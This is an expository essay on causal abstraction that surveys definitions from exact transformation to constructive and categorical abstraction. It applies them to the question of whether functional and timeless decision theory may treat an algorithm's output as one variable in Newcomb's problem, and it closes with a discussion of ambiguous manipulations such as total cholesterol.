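# Causal abstraction and the output of an algorithm as a high-level variable

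## Causal models, and the proposal to treat a function's output as a variable

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal description of a system can stand in for a more detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of a political scientist, who may explain an election through individual voters or through groups such as midwestern blue-collar workers. Human behaviour can likewise be described in terms of neurons firing or in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The simpler description is useful only if it correctly predicts what would happen if somebody changed something, and much of the theory specifies the exact conditions under which it does.

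Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, needs answers of the same kind, because an agent comparing two actions has to work out what would follow from each. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should reason as if it could set the output of its own algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, including inside the computer of someone predicting the agent. This reasoning treats several physical events, perhaps very far apart, as a single variable.

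### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that relate them. Beckers and Halpern distinguish exogenous variables, which represent outside factors and have no equations, from endogenous variables, each of which has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. Every variable has a range of possible values, and a complete setting of the exogenous variables is called a "context". Beckers and Halpern consider only models without causal loops, so the equations have exactly one solution in each context.

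*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a scribe who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. This example can be written as a small causal model. Suppose the calculator doubles the number someone enters. Let U be that number, C the number displayed and S the number the scribe writes. U is exogenous, and the equations are C = 2U and S = C. In the context U = 3, both C and S equal 6.

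An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example, the intervention usually written C ← 10 replaces C = 2U with C = 10, and the scribe then writes 10. If somebody grabs the pen and writes 10 instead, the intervention is S ← 10, which changes the paper but leaves the display at 6. By contrast, a person who merely sees a 10 on the paper and trusts both equations will infer that the display shows 10 and that someone keyed in 5. We can use an equation to infer causes from effects as well as effects from causes, but an intervention on a variable changes only that variable and its effects. Most of the dispute described below depends on this difference.

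Beckers and Halpern also give each model a set of allowed interventions, the ones the model has to get right. They describe these as the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other", for instance because we control the variables. Another reason to restrict the set is that some interventions on a detailed model have no clear counterpart in a simpler one. In one of their examples, 99 voters respond to two advertisements, and a simpler model keeps only the vote totals of three groups of 33. The simpler model can match the detailed one if the allowed interventions only run or withdraw advertisements, but if they include forcing voter 3 to vote yes, it is unclear how the group totals should change. Beckers and Halpern, writing with Eberhardt in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), accordingly describe the allowed sets as a way to keep only the interventions that a modeller can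 abstract.

### Newcomb's problem with two devices

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

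A bare version needs only two machines. A question x goes to both, and both compute the same function f. The agent's device prints A = f(x), where 1 means "take only the opaque box" and 0 means "take both". The predictor's device prints P = f(x). Each of these runs, at its own place and time, is an instance of the algorithm. The rest of the model is

B = P

W = 1,000,000·B + 1,000·(1 − A)

where B records whether the opaque box is full and W is the agent's payoff in dollars. The question x is exogenous, and A, P, B and W are endogenous. Neither device's output appears in the other's equation. The payoff for each pair of outputs is:

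| A | P | The agent takes | Opaque box | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | opaque box only | full | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 1 | both boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | 0 | opaque box only | empty | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |

When nobody interferes, A and P agree, so the payoff is either 1,000,000 or 1,000. The other two payoffs arise only if something overrides a device.

A single-instance intervention sets A and does not alter the predictor's device, so P keeps the value f(x) gives it. Switching A from 1 to 0 then raises the payoff by 1,000, from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 if P is 1 and from 0 to 1,000 if P is 0. An agent who assigns probability p to the box being full expects 1,000,000·p from taking one box and 1,000,000·p + 1,000 from taking both, so taking both has the higher expected payoff for every p.

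A joint intervention sets A and P to the same value at once. Setting both to 1 yields 1,000,000 and setting both to 0 yields 1,000, so taking one box is better by 999,000. If P matches A with probability q, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000·q and taking two has an expected value of 1,000,000·(1 − q) + 1,000. Taking one box is therefore better even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as q is above 0.5005. At the 99 per cent accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the expected values are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two.

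Both calculations are correct and use the same equations. They differ in which intervention represents the agent's choice, and the equations do not determine that.

### Three ways of asking "what if"

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should compare actions by what they cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure using a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The agent finds the node for its own action, cuts the arrows into it, sets its value and works out what changes downstream. In the two-device example, this is the single-instance intervention on A, so causal decision theorists take both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein object that the procedure holds one machine's output fixed while varying the other's, even though the outputs are logically connected and cannot differ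 if both machines work.

Evidential decision theorists instead ask what the agent should expect on learning that it had acted in a certain way. An agent that learns that A = 1 infers that f(x) = 1 and hence that the box is full, so an evidential agent takes one box. The smoking lesion problem shows how this inference differs from the joint intervention. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, cancer. An evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that smokes here and also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They treat the cases differently because the predictor represents the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. On their view, an agent should treat a change in its own output as also changing the output of the predictor's device,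 but not as changing whether it gets cancer, so their proposal depends heavily on saying which correlations come from a shared function.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses structural models to define causal and evidential decision theory unambiguously. The paper also proposes another theory, in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility, and ends with a formal analysis of Newcomb's problem.

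### A node for an abstract computation

The idea of intervening on the function itself goes back to *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), which builds its theory from an example about two calculators. One is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but has not worked out the product. A trustworthy source says the product is either 669186 or 669168.

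The observer gives each answer a probability of one half on each screen. If the screens were independent, the probability that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 would be one quarter. But Yudkowsky's observer will pay 1 dollar for a gamble that returns 10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and won't pay even 10 cents for one that returns 100 if the screens show those different answers. A shared physical history cannot explain this correlation, because the observer already knows the complete state of both machines, and in an ordinary causal model that knowledge would make the outputs independent.

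Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the unknown output of the abstract computation, with arrows to both screens. Each screen then depends on this node and on the physical state of its own calculator. Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has one fixed output, from an algorithm, such as "multiply", whose output varies with its inputs. For the two devices, the corresponding node is the value of f on the particular question x. Yudkowsky says he does not believe that computations exist in a Platonic realm, and he offers the node as a way to represent uncertainty that behaves as if it had a cause.

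Timeless decision theory adds the agent's own decision to the diagram as one of these nodes. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a mind running on copyable hardware. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., run the copy through the experiment, fill the opaque box or leave it empty depending on what the copy does, and let Andy choose at 8 a.m. A single node, the output of Andy's decision computation, determines both the copy's choice and Andy's. Andy evaluates each possible output, finds that "one box" leads to the million, and takes one box. Yudkowsky's blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states the rule as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and includes the output of every other instantiation and simulation of that computation.

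The calculator example is not enough to justify the decision rule. It gives a good reason to expect the screens to match, but nobody in the example sets a variable, and the scribe's paper showed that a sound inference need not correspond to any effect of an intervention. Yudkowsky also grants that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would have no uncertainty of this kind to represent. Intervening on the node therefore needs a separate justification. Yudkowsky's main argument is that an agent who imagines A changing while P stays fixed is imagining one computation with two different outputs, which is a visible contradiction.

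Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist replying that if a force unknown to the predictor reached in and pressed the button for one box, the agent would get nothing if the box were empty, just as the causal calculation implies. This seems right for that case. The intervention A ← 1 deletes the equation A = f(x), so it describes a device that something has overridden, and its output can differ from f(x) without mathematical contradiction. But the reply leaves open whether an agent that is still deciding should think of its own choice as an override.

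### Functional decision theory and the graph it takes as given

Yudkowsky and Soares later recast the proposal as functional decision theory. They write both theories with the operator "do", Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. If F is a variable for the value of f(x), and E for expected value, the two rules for the devices are:

- causal decision theory: choose the a that maximises E[W | do(A = a)]
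- functional decision theory: choose the a that maximises E[W | do(F = a)]

In the full theory, f is the agent's own decision procedure, so the agent's model must contain a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of Kleene's to show that this self-reference is harmless. They describe the causal agent as intervening on a token, this particular act, and the functional agent as intervening on a type, of which the act and the prediction are both instances.

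Yudkowsky and Soares's first formulation of functional decision theory used an operation that would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's beliefs to fit a world where that sentence is true, but they report that they do not know how to define such an operation. They instead require a graph that already specifies how a change in a logical variable affects everything else, and they apply Pearl's ordinary operator to it. Whoever draws the graph must therefore decide what it means to suppose that a mathematical function has a different value. Causal decision theorists also start from a given graph, but Pearl has an account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable account for logical structure, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

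Other expositions contain the same admission. Altair, in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, presents timeless decision theory as the causal theory plus logical nodes, and concedes that nobody has an algorithm for placing those nodes or assigning their probabilities. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a sympathetic survey, goes further and says it is unclear whether the timeless diagrams can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. The two devices are an example of that simple case, so they are the most favorable test for the proposal.

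All these diagrams add F as a cause of A and P. Some readers disliked this extra object from the start. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, which sets out the choice between intervening on an agent's action, its physical innards or its algorithm's output, one reader suggested relating the two physical processes directly to each other. The reader pointed out that we can call two plants similar without supposing that both are instances of an abstract plant. Causal abstraction offers a way to follow this suggestion, because F could summarize A and P, much as a group's vote total summarizes its members' votes.

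The causal theorist's own model already contains such summaries. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate enough description of a machine would contain no basic item called "the agent's action", only transistors from whose behaviour the action arises. So A is itself a high-level variable, and the causal theorist must also explain when many small events may count as one. F needs more justification, because the events it groups together occur in separate machines and either machine can fail alone. Altair argues against merging two calculators' outputs into a single node for this reason, since one of them might have a faulty carry mechanism. What would justify replacing A and P with the single variable F?

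## Five definitions of when one causal model abstracts another

The variable F is useful only if a model that contains it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the two devices. Causal modellers have turned this requirement into a series of definitions, each comparing a low-level model L with a high-level model H. The later definitions are stricter because the earlier ones also allow pairs in which nobody would regard H as a summary of L.

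### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the definition that the others build on. It uses two maps. The map τ takes each complete state of the low-level variables to a state of the high-level variables, and the map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. Each model also has a probability distribution over its contexts, so every intervention i on L produces a distribution over low-level outcomes, which we can write as Pr_L[i]. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i on L,

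τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)]

On the left, the modeller intervenes in the detailed model, runs it and summarises the outcomes. On the right, the modeller translates the intervention into the simpler model and runs that model. Both routes must give the same distribution over high-level states. When they do, mathematicians say that intervening and summarising commute, because their order does not change the result.

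The election with 99 voters illustrates an exact transformation. Both of Beckers and Halpern's models contain A₁ and A₂, which record whether the campaign airs each advertisement. The detailed model also contains the individual votes, X₁ to X₉₉, and the number of votes in favour, T. The simpler model instead contains the group totals, G₁, G₂ and G₃, and a variable T′ that records only who won. Suppose that in some context the first advertisement produces 20, 11 and 25 votes in favour in the three groups. We can set A₁ to 1 in the detailed model, compute all 99 votes and add them up by group, which gives 56 votes in favour, enough to win. If we instead set A₁ to 1 in the simpler model, its own equations must give 20, 11, 25 and a win. An exact transformation requires the two distributions of such results to agree for every allowed choice of advertisements.

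No high-level intervention reproduces the effect of forcing voter 3 to vote yes. Forcing that vote makes high values of G₁ more likely, but G₁ stays random because the other 32 votes do. Setting G₁ would make it constant, doing nothing would leave its distribution unchanged, and setting any other high-level variable would also give the wrong result. Rubenstein and colleagues point out more generally that if a low-level intervention leaves every high-level variable random, no setting of high-level variables can reproduce its effect.

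Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to be surjective and to preserve order. Surjective means that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so if people can physically carry out the low-level interventions, they can carry out the high-level ones too. The order condition concerns interventions that extend others by making the same changes and adding more. In another of their examples, a person can remove one of a room's two light bulbs and then the other, and "remove both" extends "remove the first". If one low-level intervention extends another, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation, so that a person who reasons with the simpler model can also add changes one at a time. Rubenstein and colleagues deliberately do not require the converse, because it would force ω to be one-to-one, and a high-level intervention could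 then not stand for many low-level ones.

### Uniform transformation

The commuting condition tests the models only under allowed interventions and in contexts that have positive probability. Beckers and Halpern show that, as a result, even unrelated models can satisfy it. Suppose the calculator model with its scribe and the election model each have a single context with probability 1. In the calculator's context, someone keys in 3, so the display and the paper both show 6. In the election's context, the voters produce the 56 votes above. Suppose also that the only allowed intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing, and that τ maps every state of the calculator model to the actual result of the election. Both routes then end at that result with certainty, so the election model is an exact transformation of the calculator model. A similar map in the other direction makes the calculator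 model an exact transformation of the election model.

Beckers and Halpern conclude that a well-chosen distribution can hide important differences, and they define a stricter relation that doesn't depend on one. H is a uniform transformation of L if

for every distribution Pr_L over the contexts of L, there is a distribution Pr_H over the contexts of H that makes H an exact transformation of L

with the same τ and ω throughout. To see what this adds, consider a faulty model of the scribe in which C = 2U, as before, but the scribe writes 6 whatever the display shows. Let τ leave every state as it is, and again allow only the empty intervention. If the number keyed in is certain to be 3, the faulty model gives the right outcome and counts as an exact transformation of the correct one. If the number can also be 4, the display and the paper both show 8 in the correct model. The faulty model can't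 produce that outcome under any distribution, so it isn't a uniform transformation.

Beckers and Halpern also prove that a uniform transformation amounts to a condition that anyone can check one context at a time, at least when the set of allowed interventions is countable. There has to be a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every low-level context u and allowed intervention i,

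τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

where L(u, i) is the state that L reaches in context u after intervention i. This is the commuting condition again, without the probabilities.

Beckers and Halpern write that neither of the two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, but the condition still holds with the map they describe. If τ_U sends every context of the calculator model to the one election context that produces the chosen result, both sides of the equation always equal that result. The definition of a uniform transformation therefore excludes the faulty scribe but not a τ that sends everything to one state. Beckers and Halpern's next definition adds a condition that excludes that map.

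### Deriving ω from τ

The next difficulty concerns ω. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same binary variables, X₁ and X₂:

| | Equations | Allowed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ | X₁ ← 0, X₁ ← 1 |
| M₂ | X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂ | (X₁, X₂) ← (0, 0), (X₁, X₂) ← (1, 1) |

In M₁ the variable X₁ causes X₂. In M₂ neither variable affects the other, but the only allowed interventions set both at once. Suppose τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs X₁ ← 1 in M₁ with (X₁, X₂) ← (1, 1) in M₂, and likewise for 0. Setting X₁ to 1 in M₁ also makes X₂ equal 1, through the equation for X₂. Setting both variables to 1 in M₂ produces the same state. The two models agree on every allowed intervention, so each is a uniform transformation of the other, although their causal structures differ.

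The result depends on excluding the empty intervention from both sets. Without an intervention, M₂'s variables differ in a context where U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1, but M₁ never reaches such a state. If the empty intervention were allowed, M₁ would no longer be a uniform transformation of M₂ under this τ.

Beckers and Halpern accept that the models "in a sense, work the same way" under the allowed interventions, but they object to how the interventions are paired. If τ leaves every state as it is, then "set X₁ to 1" ought to translate into "set X₁ to 1", but here it translates into an intervention on both variables. They therefore calculate ω from τ instead of choosing it freely. The proposal for F also pairs a setting of one variable with a joint setting of two, so its pairing will have to match the ω calculated from τ.

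The calculation needs one piece of notation. If x is a setting of some of the variables in a set V, then Rst(V, x), short for restriction, is the set of all complete states of V that agree with x. Writing V_L and V_H for the endogenous variables of the two models, Beckers and Halpern define the derived map ω_τ as follows:

ω_τ(X ← x) = (Y ← y) if τ(Rst(V_L, x)) = Rst(V_H, y)

To translate an intervention, a modeller collects every low-level state in which X has the value x and applies τ to each. The modeller then looks for a high-level setting y that is compatible with exactly the resulting states, no more and no fewer. There is never more than one such setting. If there is none, the intervention has no translation and ω_τ is undefined for it. In the election this gives:

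| Low-level intervention | High-level states that result | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| air the first advertisement | all those with A₁ = 1 | A₁ ← 1 |
| fix all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them in favour | all those with G₁ = 20 | G₁ ← 20 |
| set T to 70 | all those in which the proposition wins | T′ ← "wins" |
| set voter 3 to yes | all those with G₁ between 1 and 33 | none |

The last row fails because the states neither share one value of G₁ nor include every value. The calculation therefore excludes this intervention, so the modeller no longer has to do so by judgement. Rst also does not depend on the equations. It includes states such as T = 70 with all 99 people voting against, because interventions on both T and the votes could produce them.

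For M₁ and M₂, τ leaves every state unchanged, so ω_τ translates every intervention into itself. It therefore leaves X₁ ← 1 unchanged, but X₁ ← 1 is not an allowed intervention in M₂. This removes the unwanted equivalence between the two models.

Beckers and Halpern use ω_τ to define their third relation. H, with its allowed interventions I_H, is a τ-abstraction of L, with its allowed interventions I_L, if

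- τ is surjective, so that every high-level state summarises at least one low-level state;
- some surjective map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts satisfies the commuting equation above, with ω_τ in place of ω;
- I_H = ω_τ(I_L), so that the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

They require τ to be surjective because otherwise the high-level model can be more detailed than the low-level one. Their example adds a variable X* to an arbitrary model. When X* is 1, all the old equations hold, and when it is 0, the other variables behave in some arbitrary new way. If τ sends each old state to the same state with X* = 1, the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one, even though its behaviour when X* = 0 has no counterpart in the smaller model. No old state maps to X* = 0, so τ is not surjective and the larger model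 is not a τ-abstraction. The same condition excludes the map that sent every state of the calculator to one election result.

The guarantee that ω_τ gives at most one translation depends on the kind of intervention. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) considers soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a fixed value. In its example, the low-level model multiplies two integers, and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. A product is even whenever at least one factor is, so the high-level equation is an "or". Doubling the second factor always makes it even, so this soft intervention translates into an ordinary one that sets "the second factor is even" to true.

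Translation can become ambiguous when the high-level model allows soft interventions too. Suppose the two factors are never both odd, and someone replaces the multiplication with an addition. The sum is even if the factors are both even or both odd. At the high level, "true if the two variables agree" and "true if both are true" are different equations, but they give the same result in every context. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by extending the consistency requirement to settings of the variables that no context produces.

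### Strong τ-abstraction

A modeller can still make a τ-abstraction succeed by allowing few enough interventions. To remove this freedom, Beckers and Halpern let τ determine the allowed sets as well. The low-level set, I_L^τ, contains every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, and the high-level set is I_H^τ = ω_τ(I_L^τ). Then H is a strong τ-abstraction of L if

- I_H^τ contains every possible intervention on H;
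- H with I_H^τ is a τ-abstraction of L with I_L^τ.

Low-level interventions must be able to set any high-level variable, alone or in combination with others, to any of its values. The two models must also commute for every low-level intervention that has a translation, including those the modeller did not consider.

An object in the earth's gravitational field shows how this can fail. The low-level variables are the object's speed v, height h and mass m. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Beckers and Halpern consider an intervention that sets only the mass, for example to 2. An object with mass 2 can still have every possible pair of energies, depending on its speed and height, so the calculation translates "set the mass to 2" into the empty intervention. But if speed, height and mass would otherwise all be 1, the intervention raises the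 kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 and the potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62. The high-level model predicts only one pair of energies under the empty intervention, so it can't match both the original pair and the new one.

Setting one of the energies runs into the same problem. Fixing the speed and the mass while leaving the height free translates into setting the kinetic energy alone. But in the detailed model a new mass also changes the potential energy, while in the high-level model the potential energy stays the same. Beckers and Halpern therefore keep the energy model as an ordinary τ-abstraction. They allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set speed, height and mass together, which translate into interventions that set both energies. This model is useful for many purposes, but it can't be used to find out what happens if only one energy changes.

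In their example of a picture, some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. The picture is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many are black in the left half. Each half has 5,000 pixels, and the halves share the 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No setting of the pixels corresponds to a high-level intervention that makes the counts differ by more than that.

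Suppose we want to set the upper count to 4,000 and leave the left count free. Setting the upper count requires fixing every pixel in the upper half, including the quarter it shares with the left half. If 2,000 of the shared pixels are black, the left count can only lie between 2,000 and 4,500. But pictures with an upper count of 4,000 can have any left count from 1,500 to 5,000, and no choice of shared pixels allows that whole range. So no intervention on pixels translates into "set the upper count to 4,000". A modeller can set both counts together by fixing all the pixels in both halves, and Beckers and Halpern accept the model as a τ-abstraction with only those interventions. They also point out that a single variable counting all the black pixels in the two halves gives a strong abstraction, because no other high-level variable constrains it.

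### Constructive abstraction

In both examples, one part of the low-level model contributes to two high-level variables. Mass affects both energies, and the upper left quarter affects both counts. Beckers and Halpern reduce the problem to three independent binary variables and two summaries, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". Setting X₃ to 0 translates into the empty intervention, since the summaries can still take any pair of values. But in a context where only X₃ is 1, this intervention changes both summaries from 1 to 0.

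Their strictest definition rules out this kind of sharing. Let H have the variables Y₁ to Yₙ. H is a constructive τ-abstraction of L if it is a strong τ-abstraction of L and there is a partition of the low-level variables into groups Z₁ to Zₙ₊₁ such that

τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), where τⱼ calculates the value of Yⱼ from the variables in Zⱼ alone

A partition puts every variable into exactly one group. The groups Z₁ to Zₙ must not be empty. The last group contains any variables left out of the high-level model and may be empty. In the election example, each group total corresponds to its own 33 voters, T′ to T, and each advertisement to itself. Beckers and Halpern note that adding interventions at both levels is enough to make this example a constructive abstraction.

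Whether the models commute depends on the equations as well as the partition. In an example that Beckers and Halpern take from Rubenstein and colleagues, each variable in one group has a linear effect on each variable in another, and the high-level model keeps only the two averages. This works if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second. For instance, let Y₁ = X₁ + 3X₂ and Y₂ = 2X₁. Raising X₁ by 1 adds 1 to Y₁ and 2 to Y₂, while raising X₂ by 1 adds 3 to Y₁ and nothing to Y₂. Either change adds 3 to the total, so the average of the Ys is always three times the average of the Xs. A model with only the two averages therefore predicts the average of the Ys correctly, whichever X someone changes.

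*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks the summarising map into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables, a variable merge combines each group into one variable, and a value merge treats some values of a variable as the same. For the first group of 33 voters, the variable merge produces one variable with 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) values, one for each way the group can vote. The value merge then reduces these to the 34 possible totals. The paper proves that these operations can build any such map from groups to high-level variables. Unlike Beckers and Halpern's version of constructive abstraction, the paper's version lets the maps leave some low-level settings without a high-level value.

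### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common relation in practice. They also conjectured that a strong τ-abstraction is always constructive if it satisfies "a few minor technical conditions", so requiring the partition would add almost nothing. They had no proof and did not list the conditions.

A small example counts against the conjecture. Two cables carry binary signals X₁ and X₂ into a junction box with a switch S and two output sockets, Y₁ and Y₂. When S is 0, Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = X₂, and when S is 1, the box swaps the signals, so Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = X₁. The high-level model leaves out the switch and identifies each signal by the cable it came from, with Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂. τ sets Z₁ to the value of Y₁ if S is 0 and of Y₂ if S is 1, and sets Z₂ to the value at the other socket.

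Setting the switch translates into the empty intervention, as setting the mass did, but here no high-level variable changes, because τ maps each signal to the same high-level variable whichever socket carries it. Setting Z₁ alone requires fixing the switch and then setting the socket that carries the first signal. Setting one socket while leaving the switch free has no translation, since the socket might carry either signal. The two models commute for every intervention that has a translation, so the high-level model is a strong τ-abstraction. It is not a constructive one under this τ, because Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on the switch and both sockets, so the low-level variables cannot be partitioned into a separate group for each.

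The example does not strictly refute the conjecture, because the technical conditions were never specified. But a condition that excluded the example would have to rule out an acyclic model with five binary variables and very simple equations, and such a condition is hard to call minor.

A different choice of low-level variables removes the obstacle. If we describe the junction box by S, Z₁ and Z₂ instead of S, Y₁ and Y₂, we lose no information, and the high-level model then differs only in ignoring S. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines a two-step relation of this kind, called abstraction-under-translation. A modeller first applies a one-to-one change of variables from a permitted class, then groups the new variables in the usual way.

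*Causal Abstraction* gives a numerical example of such a change of variables. Two real-valued variables store two bits as the coordinates of a point that has been rotated by 20 degrees. Neither variable corresponds to either bit, but rotating the axes back gives each bit its own variable. How much an abstraction-under-translation tells us about a system depends on the permitted class of changes, because a very broad class would include changes that bear little relation to the system's working parts.

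### Graphs and categories

Constructive abstraction resembles the common practice of grouping several nodes in a causal graph and treating them as one. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, worked out how closely the two correspond. The grouped nodes form a cluster graph, in which every low-level variable belongs to one cluster. An arrow connects two clusters if an arrow connects a member of one to a member of the other, and a two-headed edge connects them if their members share an outside influence. The arrows between clusters must not form a loop. The graph records how the variables are grouped but not how their values combine.

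Schooltink and Zennaro prove that cluster graphs match the abstractions that commute, use every low-level variable, and map the values of each group one-to-one to the values of its high-level variable. For these abstractions, the grouping alone determines which arrows the high-level graph must have. The one-to-one condition rules out the group totals, because the high-level variable for a cluster of 33 voters would have to preserve how each person voted. For maps that discard detail, the same rules for drawing arrows can still describe the structure, but some of the arrows may be unnecessary.

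Having to use every variable is also a restriction. Schooltink and Zennaro illustrate this with a model in which smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which in turn cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. A researcher who cannot measure tar has no good cluster for it. If the researcher groups it with smoking, smoking and pollution can no longer be set independently. If the researcher groups it with lung cancer, the graph shows cancer as a direct cause of shortness of breath. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define partial cluster graphs, which may drop variables. Dropping tar leaves arrows from both causes to both effects, plus a two-headed edge between the effects, because tar influenced both. The dropped variables play the same role as the last group in Beckers and Halpern's partition.

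Schooltink and Zennaro also compare constructive τ-abstraction with α-abstraction, which specifies separately how variables correspond and how their values correspond. The two are equivalent if every combination of values of the low-level variables arises in some context. The model of the two devices does not satisfy this condition, because no question x makes A and P differ when both devices run normally.

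Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate the definitions in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They treat each model as a way to answer queries, such as what distribution of outputs follows from an intervention. Their basic condition is that summarising the inputs and then answering the high-level query gives the same result as answering the low-level query and then summarising the outputs. In category theory, a family of maps that satisfies this condition for every query is a natural transformation, and they show that exact transformations and constructive abstractions are both special cases.

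Lorenz and Tull also distinguish abstractions by whether they map queries from the low level to the high level or the reverse. An upward abstraction maps a specific low-level intervention, such as a particular way of fixing the 33 votes in the first group, to its high-level counterpart, here G₁ ← 20. This is how ω works in an exact transformation. A downward abstraction maps a high-level query that leaves the value open, such as the effect of setting G₁, to a low-level query that also leaves the values open, here the effect of setting those 33 votes. They argue that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally downward, although it is usually defined in the upward form. In the downward form, the partition directly determines which low-level variables to set.

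Their framework also leads to a stricter relation than any of Beckers and Halpern's. A constructive abstraction compares what the two models predict under interventions. A mechanism-level abstraction also matches each high-level equation with a particular arrangement of low-level equations, and Lorenz and Tull prove which conditions on the partition make this possible. Englberger and Dhami had independently defined causal abstraction as a natural transformation in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025). According to Lorenz and Tull, that definition needs a correction, after which it coincides with the mechanism-level relation.

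## High-level variables that can be set in ways with different effects

A high-level variable usually leaves out detail, so that several low-level states give it the same value. In the election, G₁ is 20 whenever 20 of the first 33 voters vote in favour, and the result does not depend on which 20. In other systems the missing detail changes the outcome. Setting the high-level variable is then an ambiguous manipulation, because different ways of producing the chosen value have different effects. F would have this problem if one of its values covered settings of the two devices that lead to different payoffs.

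### Total cholesterol

The standard example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), in which Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets that lower the total differ in how much of each kind they remove, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

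An invented formula shows the problem in numbers. Let T = LDL + HDL be the total and let R = 2·LDL − HDL be a risk score. Two people can then have the same total and very different scores:

| LDL | HDL | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Under the derived map ω_τ, setting the two kinds of cholesterol to 150 and 50 translates into T ← 200, and so does setting both to 100. A high-level model that contains only T and R must give one value of R for T ← 200, so it gets at least one of these interventions wrong. Restricting the allowed interventions can remove the conflict, but different restrictions give different equations. If people always set the two kinds to equal amounts, R = T/2 is exactly right. If they always set three times as much LDL as HDL, R = 1.25·T is. Neither equation describes the effect of total cholesterol in general.

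Spirtes and Scheines work with probabilities and treat each kind of cholesterol as either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

In their population, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8.

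Spirtes and Scheines consider how to answer honestly the question "what does setting the total to medium do?" One could report both results, average them using probabilities for the underlying states, or say that the question has no determinate answer. Reporting 0.1 alone would be misleading, but a randomised trial gives this kind of answer. A trial of one drug measures the effect of changing the total in that drug's way, and the data give no sign that another drug might have the opposite effect.

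Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on which effect we ask about. In a second version of the example, heart disease has probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 depending on whether the total is low, medium or high, and the mixture makes no difference. Setting the total to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease. The model also contains another disease, which has probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. The effect on that disease still depends on which mixture produces the medium total.

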